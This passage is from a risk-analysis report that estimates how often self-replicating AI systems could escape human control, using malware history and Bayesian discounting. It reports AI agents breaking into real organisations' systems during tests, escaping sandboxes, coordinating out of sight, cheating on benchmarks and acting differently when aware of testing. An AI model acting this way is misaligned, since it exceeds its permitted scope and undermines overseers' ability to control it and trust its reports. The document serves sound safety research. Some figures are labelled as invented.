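
### Matching the end states

F counts releases that nobody stopped within a year. Loss of control is a different outcome, in which people can no longer correct, constrain or shut down an AI system. A replicator can persist for years without causing loss of control.

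*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of them concrete enough to assign a cost. It distinguishes three degrees of loss of control.

| Degree | Meaning | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm, relatively easy to contain, below about $1.4 billion | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult but possible to contain | 8 |
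| Strict loss of control | Maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction | 4 |

The $1.4 billion line is the inflation-adjusted value of a 2011 US government threshold for treating a cyberattack on data as a national-level event. Stix and colleagues don't regard Deviation as loss of control.

Stix and colleagues define persistence as the difficulty of interrupting the harm, either by preventing further harmful actions or by halting a harmful process already under way. An uncontained release need not be very persistent in this sense. Conficker counts as uncontained, but it was not very persistent once its operators had largely abandoned it in 2009, although its copies kept running.

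WannaCry and NotPetya show that the cost of a worm is a poor guide to whether anyone contained it. WannaCry stopped after seven hours and cost about $1 billion, just under the threshold for the Bounded category. NotPetya cost about $10 billion, which would be enough for that category if an AI system had done the same damage. The least costly of the 12 scenarios is higher still, at about $30 billion.

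A program that persists but does little harm could not appear on the graph that Stix and colleagues drew. They used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so every scenario falls on the diagonal. They acknowledge that the two need not be equal in general. An analyst who borrows a persistence rate from malware has to separate them again, which takes one more factor:

frequency of loss of control = F × s

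Here s is the chance that an uncontained AI replicator leads to loss of control. The malware record can't be used to estimate s. None of the ten most common viruses of 1991 took control of anything important away from people. This isn't evidence about s, because a program that only copied itself between diskettes had no way to take control.

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5, which also separates spread from harm. Levels 1 to 3 depend on where and how often warning signs appear. Level 4 adds measurable harm, and level 5 adds harm at scale and the failure of corrective measures. An AI replicator that spread widely and did nothing else could stay below level 5 for years.

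The one-year rule is too lenient for some AI systems, though, because it ignores leftover copies as long as new infections fall below 1 percent of their peak. This was reasonable for Stuxnet, whose remaining copies no longer spread. But *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) warns that a rogue AI system might survive containment and stay hidden while people are tempted to restore the infrastructure they had disabled. If a few surviving copies could restart the outbreak, the comparable malware outcome is a failure to eradicate, which is more common than a failure to contain. Five of the six releases in the earlier survival table still had running copies when someone last checked, although most releases in that table were worms known for lasting.

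The severity of the threat also changes which countermeasures count as available. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites a RAND report on extreme options against a rogue AI system, such as high-altitude electromagnetic pulses or an attempt to shut down the global internet. The coding rule excludes measures that would do more harm than the program, which rules these out for Conficker but might allow them against an AI system that threatened far greater harm. A dangerous AI system could therefore be harder than malware to stop by ordinary means and still not be uncontainable in the strict sense.

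### Discounting a doubtful reference class

An analyst may doubt that DOS viruses resemble AI replicators but still not want to ignore them. Bayesian methods, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* recommends for combining prior beliefs with sparse data, allow a compromise. Statisticians call it a power prior. The analyst raises the likelihood of the old data to a power a between 0 and 1, where 1 means full weight and 0 means none. Let p be the chance that a release proves uncontained, which is e × u. With ten successes and 740 failures, the discounted likelihood is

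p^(10a)·(1 − p)^(740a)

At a = 0.1 this becomes p·(1 − p)^74, which is the likelihood of one success and 74 failures. The 10/750 now counts as 1/75, the same share with a tenth of the evidence. Multiplying by the Jeffreys prior from the previous section gives

p^0.5·(1 − p)^73.5

This is a beta distribution with parameters 1.5 and 74.5. Its mean is 2.0 percent and its 95 percent interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 6 percent.

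| Weight a | Data count as | Mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 in 750 | 1.4% | 0.7 to 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 5 in 375 | 1.5% | 0.5 to 2.9% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 75 | 2.0% | 0.1 to 6% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 in 7.5 | 7% | 0.02 to 30% |

The mean rises as the weight falls because the Jeffreys prior always adds half a success and half a failure, which matter more when there is less data. In the last row, the viruses contribute only a tenth of a success, less than the half the prior adds. An analyst who trusts the record that little has almost no information, so the interval is wide.

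A weight of 0.1 means that ten DOS viruses count as much evidence as one AI replicator would. Nobody can calculate the right weight until there are AI releases to compare with the viruses, so the analyst has to use judgement and should report results for several weights. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* describes increasingly thorough levels of analysis, the highest of which presents a family of risk curves. A table showing the result for each weight is a simple version of such a family.

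The main benefit of a low weight is that new evidence changes the estimate more. Suppose people release 20 AI replicators and defenders stop all but one. The mean then rises from 1.4 to 1.5 percent at full weight, and from 2.0 to 2.6 percent at a weight of 0.1.

Discounting widens the interval but leaves the estimated share roughly the same, so it doesn't correct a bias. If AI replicators are harder to stop than viruses were, the true share is higher than 1.3 percent, and the analyst has to raise the estimate separately and give a reason for doing so.

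### An illustrative annual figure

Suppose there are two releases of self-copying AI systems a year. This number is invented. At a weight of 0.1, the mean share of 2.0 percent gives F = 2 × 0.020 = 0.04 uncontained releases a year, or about one every 25 years. The ends of the interval give roughly one every 350 years and one every eight years.

The next table varies the invented release rate as well.

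| Releases per year (illustrative) | F at the bottom of the interval | F at the mean | F at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 1 | 3 |

Moving down a column changes F by a factor of 500, and moving across a row changes it by a factor of about 40. If the real uncertainty about r is roughly this wide, better evidence about how often releases will happen would improve the annual figure more than better malware history would.

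These figures leave out s, so none of them is a frequency of loss of control. If 1 in 20 uncontained replicators (another invented number) led to loss of control, the middle figure of 0.04 would become 0.002 a year, or one event in 500 years. Two of the three numbers behind that result are made up, so it only illustrates the arithmetic.

### Intent to spread

The weight an analyst gives the malware record should depend on how AI replicators differ from viruses. One difference is that virus writers usually wanted their programs to spread, while AI developers mostly want theirs contained. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* points out that the AI models in a May 2026 experiment reproduced because researchers at Palisade Research told them to, not by their own decision. The researchers also gave them the tools and directed them at deliberately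 vulnerable machines.

This difference mainly affects r. If a criminal releases an AI worm on purpose, intent is no reason to reject the malware values of e and u. An AI agent acting on its own would first have to copy or recreate its weights, the large files of numbers that make up the model. That extra step should make such releases rarer. But *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports that frontier agents have already tried to copy themselves out in controlled evaluations, so an analyst can't set this part of r to zero by assuming that AI systems never try.

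Intent could also affect u, because an AI system acting for itself has no human operator for police to arrest. It may also have no command server like Retadup's that could be seized.

### Adaptation

A DOS virus could not respond to the people removing it. Even viruses that encrypted each copy differently used a fixed method. An AI system might detect that defenders had blocked one way of spreading and try another. Wisakanto and colleagues compare modelling such a system to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. If this is right, u is higher for AI than for viruses, and possibly much higher.

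Malware has adapted before, through its operators. When defenders blocked the domain names used by Conficker's operators, the operators released a new version of the worm, and defenders adapted in turn. But the operators needed weeks to make that change, and an AI system might need much less time.

Defenders could use AI as well. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* discusses a proposal for a "hunter/killer" AI agent that would track down and remove a rogue one. The paper cautions that the hunter would probably have to be as unconstrained as its target, which would leave defenders with a second system to control.

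The replies don't remove this objection. Conficker lasted mainly because owners neglected infected machines, and an adaptive replicator could exploit the same neglect while also evading attentive defenders. On this objection alone, the 1.3 percent is more likely to be too low than too high, but no record exists for calculating by how much.

### Size and computing needs

A DOS virus fitted on a diskette and ran on any ordinary PC. The model in one of the Palisade tests had a weight file of about 119 gigabytes, which takes more than two and a half hours to send over a 100-megabit connection. Experts interviewed by Live Science said that moving so much data through a monitored company network would look suspicious, and that the most powerful models currently need too much hardware to copy themselves this way. Slow copying and a shortage of suitable machines reduce new infections, and conspicuous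 traffic speeds up removal, so all three lower both the reproduction number and e.

The value of u also depends on where the system runs. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), shutting down an AI system is relatively easy if it runs only in data centres, and much harder if it has spread to personal computers. DOS viruses were on personal computers from the start, so the value of u from malware may be too high for a large model that needs a data centre.

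The advantage may not last. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* predicts that each generation of models will bring self-replication closer to being possible on cheap, widely available hardware. *The Closing Window* argues that even a frontier model is small enough to run on a cluster of computers that nobody monitors. If the cluster's owner wanted to keep the system, no one would remove it, and it could persist without spreading at all, let alone with a reproduction number above 1. The one-year rule would class it as contained, even though authorities might not know where it was.

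Evidence about the abilities involved also goes out of date quickly. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* stated that AI systems had shown persistence only in certain laboratory settings and could not reliably complete key steps of self-replication, such as passing the identity checks for renting cloud computers. Three months later, the Palisade researchers reported that the success rate of Anthropic's models at copying themselves had risen from 6 to 81 percent within a year. The tests used easy targets and had no active defenders, so the 81 percent figure can't be used as e. But an analyst who set e near zero because AI systems could not copy themselves would now have to revise it.

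### Stronger defences

A rate from the DOS era could be too high for today, because defences have improved, as Halstead and Righetti describe. In 1991, many PC owners had no antivirus software, and nobody could repair millions of machines overnight. Microsoft claimed that WannaCry compromised no known users of Windows 10, its newest system at the time. Modern security tools can also recognise unusual behaviour, such as one machine suddenly scanning a whole network, even from a program they have not seen before.

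Better defences may have lowered e more than u. Conficker, Retadup and the PlugX worm all appeared after automatic updates became common, yet lasted for years on machines that were old, offline or badly maintained. They show that a replicator can survive on poorly defended machines even when most machines have strong defences. But they are famous because they lasted, so they don't show that u is high today.

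AI also makes attacks faster. Halstead and Righetti think that 90 percent of users of widely used software probably install a patch within two weeks to three months. They report that Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, wrote its first exploit for one set of newly patched Windows flaws 31 minutes after the patch became available. They expect better AI exploit-writing to raise the risk from worms in the first few months after a model's release. The longer-term effect is unclear, because developers can use the same models to find flaws before releasing their software. An analyst who lowers the malware rate because of modern defences should therefore state which period the estimate covers.

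### The freedom to pick a convenient class

An analyst who wants a low or a high rate can get either from the same IBM data by choosing which viruses to count. Counting only the four most common viruses of 1991 gives 0.5 percent of the whole collection, while counting every virus ever seen in an incident gives 15 to 20 percent. With two releases a year, the lower rate implies one event per century and the higher rate about one every three years.

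Murray and colleagues admit that their method is biased towards historically common scenarios. They think this is acceptable for a forecast of the next 12 months, since novel scenarios are probably a small part of the risk over that period. That reasoning doesn't apply to an estimate of AI loss of control, because an uncontrollable AI replicator would itself be novel. Experts had mentioned AI worms to Murray and colleagues as something new that AI might make possible.

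Someone who relies on intuition to call loss of control "very unlikely" has also compared it with something, but hasn't said what. Halstead and Righetti defend numerical estimates partly because such estimates show why people disagree. Two analysts who get 0.5 percent and 17 percent can quickly find out that they counted different events.

The analyst can limit this freedom by writing down the class, the weight and the time limit before calculating, and by asking someone with the opposite expectation to choose a class too. The analyst can then check whether the choice of class affects the decision. Suppose a regulator would require new safeguards at an expected frequency above one event in a thousand years. With two releases a year, both classes exceed that threshold, so the regulator doesn't have to choose between them. If the threshold is one event in 20 years, the two classes lead to opposite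 decisions, and the regulator should know this.

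## Checking the estimate against counts of AI incidents

Logs from tests of AI systems look like a better source than malware history because they include the runs in which nothing went wrong, and the antivirus laboratories of the 1990s left no record of those. The UK AI Security Institute's post *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a transcript as a log of the task instruction, the model's reasoning, its use of tools and what the tools return. An analyst with every transcript could count both the escapes and the runs that stayed within bounds.

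In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published counts from its own transcripts. They come with a denominator, but definitions, missed cases and the choice of denominator affect these counts as much as they do the malware record.

### Four incidents and two denominators

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet found three incidents in which it gained unauthorized access to the systems of real organisations. The test instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The rate is one incident per 47,002 runs. One incident consisted of four runs in which Claude attacked the same organisation, so counting runs instead of incidents gives six, or one in 23,501.

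The review had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. In September Anthropic disclosed that these contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents, or about one per 120 million transcripts, and no others of similar or worse severity.

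Anthropic also built simulated versions of the tests to see how often its models would misbehave in them.

| Event | Exposure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | 141,006 test runs | 1 in 47,002 |
| Run with an intrusion | The same 141,006 runs | 1 in 23,501 |
| Incident | About 481 million transcripts of all kinds | 1 in 120 million |
| Severely harmful action by Claude Mythos 5 | 150 simulated runs designed to provoke one | 82% |

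The incident rates in the first and third rows differ by a factor of more than 2,500, although the second scan added only one incident.

All four incidents were unauthorized intrusions. None involved self-sustaining replication or led to an irrecoverable loss of control. Anthropic reports that no model copied itself out in the first three incidents, and that each of the four involved single instances of Claude working alone. The runs ended after 10 to 34 hours of active work. Under the coding rule for malware, these incidents are not releases of a replicator, so they belong in neither the numerator nor the denominator of the uncontained share.

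### What the scans could have missed

Incidents recorded in a complete log can still go uncounted if no one reads it. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had monitored some high-risk tests but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A 1 percent sample (an invented figure) would have had about a 7 percent chance of including at least one of the seven runs. Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations by July 30, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

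The larger scan found all four known incidents, but this is limited evidence that it found every incident. If a scan catches each incident with probability c, it catches all four with probability c⁴. This is about 5 percent at c = 0.47, so a scan that misses about half of all incidents could still have found these four. They were also an easy test, since Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the scan. A capture–recapture estimate from the overlap between the two searches suggests that no incidents are missing, but this method underestimates the total when both searches favour the same cases.

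Other published counts have no denominator. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* cites 44 incidents documented by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. That count includes fabricated results as well as escapes from test environments, and it may be far from complete. A letter to OpenAI reproduced by Capitol Releases quotes an OpenAI employee, via *Time*, as saying that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company. After an initial scan of its own evaluations, METR (2026) found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. An analyst would need the number of runs to turn that zero into an upper limit with the rule of three.

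METR may eventually supply a better count for Anthropic. The two signed an agreement for METR to investigate the four incidents independently, initially for eight weeks. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR's list of updates, whose latest entry is from November 5, 2026, contains no report from the investigation. It does include *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but that review is based solely on Anthropic's own report.

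### Choosing the right exposure

Anthropic's ratios do not measure containment failure, whether that means a model getting out of its test environment or people being unable to stop what it did next.

A test environment fails when it has an open connection that its operators believe is closed, whether or not the model uses it. The failure rate should therefore be the number of environments that were supposed to be sealed but were not, divided by the number that were supposed to be sealed. Anthropic counted intrusions instead. It believed Claude could have reached the internet in all 141,006 of its runs, so they may include many open connections that Claude never misused. Counting environments also avoids treating a thousand runs with the same faulty setting as a thousand separate tests of the barrier. This matters here because one outside partner had built the tests in all four incidents.

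Estimating the chance that people fail to stop an escaped replicator requires cases in which one escaped. The AI incidents include no such cases, so they provide no estimate.

The ratios come closest to measuring how often Claude intrudes when it can, but both denominators are probably too large for that. They should count only runs with an open connection and some reason to use it. If only 1,000 of the 141,006 runs met both conditions (another invented figure), the six runs with intrusions would give a rate of 0.6 percent, about 140 times the published one. The 481 million transcripts are a worse denominator because they include logs from subagents, helpers that a model starts for part of a task. One piece of work can therefore produce several transcripts, much as one worm can produce thousands of files.

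Figures from OpenAI suggest that the type of task matters a great deal. In a 2026 test, OpenAI's agents set up an improvised message board, and some went on to break into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, turns this into a ratio:

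(0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700) = 47

If both percentages refer to the same 898 tasks, an unsolved task was therefore 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up on the message board. This figure concerns unauthorized coordination rather than intrusion, but an analyst who pooled solvable and unsolvable tasks would still get a rate that depended mainly on the proportion of each.

### Attempts and permissions

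Bouke treats each run as a series of attempts. At each attempt the agent may complete the task, stop safely, or escape, meaning that it has an effect outside its permitted scope. Any of these outcomes ends the run, so an agent that has finished or stopped can no longer escape. Otherwise the run continues until it uses up its budget of attempts.

The chance of escape at a given attempt has two factors:

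e = a × b

Here a is the chance that the agent tries something outside its scope, and b is the chance that the environment lets the attempt succeed. (This e is unrelated to the e in the previous section, the chance that a release establishes itself.) Halving either a or b halves e. Better training mainly lowers a, while a properly sealed test environment lowers b.

Two experiments that Bouke cites show why attempts and successes should be counted separately. In one, by Yu, Carroll and Bentley, agents attempted prohibited actions in 82 percent of runs and succeeded in 41 percent, so the environment allowed about half. In the other, agents made such attempts in 23 of 25 runs (92 percent) and succeeded in three (12 percent). An analyst who saw only the successes would conclude that the second group behaved better, even though it made attempts slightly more often.

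Each of the two factors depends on both the agent and the environment. An agent may try more often after meeting a weak barrier, and whether an attempt succeeds depends on what the agent tries. In an experiment by Ying and colleagues, restoring the agents' original restrictions cut escapes from 62 percent to zero. The tools for escaping still worked, so the drop came entirely from a, how often the agents tried.

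To get from one attempt to a whole run, let h be the chance that the run ends at a given attempt for any of the three reasons. If the chances stay constant, the run reaches attempt t with probability (1 − h)^(t−1) and then escapes with probability e. Adding these up over K attempts gives

P(escape within K attempts) = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

Suppose an agent faces an impossible task and e is 0.1 percent. The table compares an agent that has a 0.9 percent chance of stopping safely at each attempt with one that never stops.

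| Attempts allowed | Escapes, if the agent sometimes stops | Escapes, if it never stops |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 6.3% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 63% |

A test limited to ten attempts would give the two agents the same score. The difference appears only in long runs, and one of Anthropic's incidents involved 1,881 actions. An escape rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts and the rate of safe stops. In ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that agents can pass only by cheating, cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5 fell from 54 to 9 percent when it could refer a task to a human. Bouke notes that the totals don't reveal whether the option only gave the model a way to stop or also made it less inclined to cheat.

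Even a well-measured value of *a* may not apply outside tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they know they are being tested. If awareness is the reason, test results understate the risk in real use. There is also evidence that tests overstate the risk. In Anthropic's simulations, two newer models took severely harmful actions in about a third of runs, and only when they had stated that the environment was fake. They might be more careful with systems they believed were real.

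### What the published records leave out

Bouke audited 22 incidents and 102 evaluations published between January 2025 and September 2026, asking whether each one recorded what the model needs.

| Information | Evaluations that record it, at least partly |
|---|---|
| An out-of-scope effect or a rule-breaking shortcut | 87 of 102 |
| Safe stopping as an outcome of its own | 26 |
| Both of these | 20 |
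| Blocked attempts, separately from successful ones | 23 |
| Running out of budget, separately from failing | 20 |
| Whether the agent knew its budget | 10 |
| Step-by-step records that others can download | 26 |
| Everything needed for a full estimate | 0 |

The evaluations also used 17 different units for an attempt, from a single tool call to a minute of running time, so an analyst can't simply pool their rates.

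Most of the counts depend on judgement. A second reader independently read a sample of the evaluations and agreed with the first reader on the unit of an attempt only half the time. Bouke then rechecked 50 evaluations against the original sources. The zero in the last row depends less on judgement, because it holds even if every doubtful answer is counted in the evaluations' favour.

The incident reports have similar gaps. Nine of the 22 don't make clear whether the agent could have completed its task within the permitted scope, and five don't record whether it stopped. In 20 of the 22, the environment allowed the agent to have an effect outside its scope. This share can't be read as the rate at which barriers fail, because blocked attempts rarely lead to an incident report. The malware record has the same selection effect, since the famous worms entered it because they spread.

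The 22 incidents are also not independent. At least six, involving models from Anthropic, Google and Meta, occurred in tests run with the same evaluation company, Irregular. An analyst could count these as six incidents or as one common weakness. The same choice arises with WannaCry and NotPetya, which used the same exploit.

### Updating the malware prior

The previous section discounted the 1991 virus record to a tenth of its weight. Together with the Jeffreys prior, that record counts as 1.5 uncontained releases out of 76, or 2.0 percent. If x of n AI replicators later prove uncontained, the updated estimate is

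(1.5 + x)/(76 + n)

The result depends on what the analyst enters for x and n. The table applies the formula to Anthropic's incidents in four ways.

| Treatment of the incidents | x and n | Updated share |
|---|---|---|
| Not releases of a replicator | 0 and 0 | 2.0% |
| Four releases, all contained | 0 and 4 | 1.9% |
| Four releases, none contained | 4 and 4 | 6.9% |
| Every transcript is a contained release | 0 and 481 million | 1 in 320 million |

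Only the first treatment is right. The last would replace the malware record with a meaningless number, because a replicator could have escaped in almost none of the transcripts.

Anthropic's counts are relevant to how often releases happen because they provide an estimate of the chance of an intrusion per run. With a Jeffreys prior, three incidents in 141,006 runs give an estimate of about one intrusion in 40,000 runs, with a 95 percent interval from one in 167,000 to one in 18,000. If the incidents had a common cause and count as one event, the estimate is about one in 94,000, with an interval from one in 1.3 million to one in 30,000.

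These are rates of intrusion, so the analyst still has to multiply by the share of intrusions in which a system starts copies of itself on other people's machines. That happened in none of the four incidents, but four are too few to establish that self-copying is rare. Even if the true share were 50 percent, there would be about a 6 percent chance of seeing no cases in four incidents.

The intrusion rate was also measured under unusual conditions that have since changed. The models had instructions to attack a target and ran without the safeguards of Anthropic's public products. After the incidents, Anthropic paused the tests and added monitors that block escape attempts and end the run. The old rate may be as poor a guide to the new tests as the worm outbreaks of 2001 were to the security of Windows after automatic updates.

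The incidents also give a little evidence of how quickly defenders would notice a replicator. Anthropic found the January intrusion in August. In another case in Bouke's audit, an OpenAI agent reached an Australian government statistics portal on June 18, and OpenAI detected it 54 days later. These delays are a reason for caution about u, the chance that nobody stops an established replicator. They don't justify a new value for u, because a replicator active on thousands of machines would probably attract attention sooner than a single intrusion.

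### When AI counts should replace the prior

AI data should replace the malware record once they measure the same event with a known denominator. That requires a list, which doesn't exist yet, of AI replicators that ran on machines their operators didn't control, including those that died out, with a year of follow-up for each.

The updating formula gradually reduces the influence of the malware record. At a weight of one tenth, 76 AI releases would count as much as all the earlier evidence. The next table shows invented outcomes.

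| Uncontained AI releases | With the malware record | AI data alone (Jeffreys prior) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| 1 of 20 | 2.6% | 7.1% |
| 3 of 20 | 4.7% | 17% |
| 30 of 200 | 11% | 15% |

The third row supports dropping the malware record early. If the discounted record were a good guide, three or more uncontained releases in 20 would occur less than 2 percent of the time. Such a result suggests that AI replicators behave differently from viruses, and averaging the two would hide the difference. The analyst should set this test before the data arrive, because otherwise it is tempting to drop the malware record only when the new result is alarming, or only when it is reassuring.

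The analyst can replace the parts of the estimate one at a time. They can already use test logs to inform the breach rate, if companies publish how many environments they checked and how many were open. The chance that a release establishes itself could come next, from records of AI replicators that spread or died out within weeks. The analyst will probably replace the malware value of u last, because doing so takes the full year of follow-up.
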